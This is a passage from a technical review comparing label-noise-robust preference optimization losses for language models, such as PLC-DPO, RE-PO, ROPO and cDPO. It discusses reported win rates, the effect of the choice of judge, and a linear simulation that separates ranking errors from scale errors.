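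The tie loss equals the reversed loss when z is positive and the plain loss when z is negative. PLC-DPO is therefore label smoothing with a separate α for each pair, and α can exceed one half. Subtracting the average margin makes the weights less informative about flipped labels. If the average margin is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a standardized margin of −1, which counts as evidence of a reversed label in PLC-DPO even though the original margin is positive and so matches the label.

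In Luo and colleagues' runs, PLC-DPO put about 11% of its weight on reversed labels. The share of this correction that fell on flipped pairs matched the flip rate at 10%, 20% and 30%, as expected by chance. RW-DPO was better targeted, with 26% to 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, but its policies were no better. Finding the flipped labels therefore seems to have made little difference to the win rate.

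The amount of smoothing does not explain the result either. With 10% flips, cDPO gave reversed labels a weight of 10% and won 43.9% of comparisons, while PLC-DPO won 53.7%. The two methods differ in which margins they restrain. cDPO caps every margin, while PLC-DPO mostly holds back pairs whose margins are already below average and lets the large ones grow. Luo and colleagues also observe that reducing the weight of contradicted pairs makes the remaining margins larger. The sigmoid loss, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO may therefore all move the policy further than DPO does at the same β.

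These methods may also help by giving less weight to hard pairs. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions Selective DPO, which removes pairs too difficult for the model, whether or not their labels are right. A loss that gives little weight to labels the model disagrees with does something similar. Only a comparison at equal KL divergence could separate this effect from that of the policy's distance from the reference model.

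### Judges and home advantage

A proposed method usually wins in the paper that introduces it, and RE-PO, by Cao and colleagues, shows how much this can matter. RE-PO applies the forward correction with a separate flip rate for each annotator, estimated during training. An annotator's reliability is the average probability that their labels are correct, given the model's predictions. Like any forward correction with a flip rate below one half, the loss only slows learning from labels that look wrong, although RE-PO describes it as reversing them.

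Cao and colleagues applied this method to DPO and three other preference losses, using Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They report win rates on AlpacaEval 2 up to 7.0 points higher than with the unmodified losses. Cho and colleagues got much weaker results with RE-PO. They trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch without added flips and compared each policy with one-epoch DPO on seven benchmarks. UltraFeedback's labels come from a single judge, GPT-4, so RE-PO had only one reliability to estimate. These are the win rates averaged over the seven benchmarks, where 50% means equal to DPO:

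| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Phi-2, 2.7B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 46.3 | 46.4 | 45.5 |
| rDPO | 50.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.8 | 51.1 | 47.4 |
| RE-PO | 53.4 | 51.3 | 44.0 |
| ROPO | 51.3 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 |

With the largest model, RE-PO did worse than plain DPO on six of the seven benchmarks. The table's results for ROPO and cDPO are also useful, because Cho and colleagues had no reason to favour either method. ROPO, whose loss is mostly the sigmoid loss, did well here and in the chat test, which makes the advantage of that kind of loss more credible. cDPO did worse than DPO with all three models, as it did in the film-review and UltraFeedback tests.

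The rDPO row may not show results for the unbiased correction. Cho and colleagues attribute this baseline to a 2024 paper by Park and others, and a paper by a Park and others proposed a length penalty for DPO with nearly the same abbreviation.

The choice of judge changed the size of the gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a second set of comparisons for some of the 7-billion-parameter policies:

| Benchmark and method | Main judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
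|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, ROPO | 58.9 | 56.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO | 61.4 | 56.8 |
| Vicuna, ROPO | 71.9 | 55.0 |
| Vicuna, PLC-DPO | 76.9 | 61.3 |

Both methods still beat DPO, but their leads on Vicuna shrank by more than half, and PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 almost disappeared. Vicuna has only 80 prompts, so each of its win rates has a standard error of around five points. The other win rates in this section mostly come from one judge each, including those in a second test by Chowdhury and colleagues. They trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without added flips and measured how much each loss improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. With GPT-2 large as the trained model and Llama-2-13B-chat as the judge, the improvement was 22.2% for DPO, 18.3% for cDPO and 24.3% for rDPO. With Llama-2-7B as the trained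 model and GPT-4 as the judge, it was 45.8%, 39.2% and 51.2%. The team tuned the rate of 0.1 for rDPO and reused it for cDPO, which puts cDPO at a disadvantage.

### Tests that separate order from scale

None of these comparisons matched the policies' KL divergence from the starting model, and the PPO comparison did not include a plain reward model with rescaled rewards. Nishimori and colleagues and Luo and colleagues each used a single β for all losses. Of the controls from the previous section, these flipped-label comparisons included only accuracy on clean pairs, which Luo and colleagues measured. Their results suggest that rDPO's advantage over DPO did not come from ordering responses better. The policy may simply have moved further from the starting model, but confirming this would require the KL divergence.

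Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation that measures order and scale separately. Each comparison has numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, as in a linear explicit reward model. The angle between the learned and true weights determines how many pairs the model misorders. The relative error also counts mistakes in the overall size of the weights. These are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%, with each method's settings tuned on clean validation labels:

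| Loss | Relative error, random flips | Angle error, random flips | Relative error, biased flips | Angle error, biased flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's logistic loss | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Forward correction | 0.385 | 0.374 | 0.530 | 0.571 |

Under random flips, the unbiased correction removed about a third of the relative error but left the angle unchanged. With the normally distributed features in this simulation, an angle of 0.383 radians means that about 12% of pairs are ranked in the wrong order, with or without the correction. Smoothing raised the relative error slightly, to 0.674. The biased flips, which were more common on pairs with certain features, pulled the learned weights in the wrong direction. The unbiased correction didn't fix this, but the forward correction helped slightly.

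Luo and colleagues explain that random flips don't bias the direction of the learned weights when the features are normally distributed, so a different loss can improve mainly the scale of the weights. A language model is not linear, and flips can change the order of its rewards when the comparisons are uneven.
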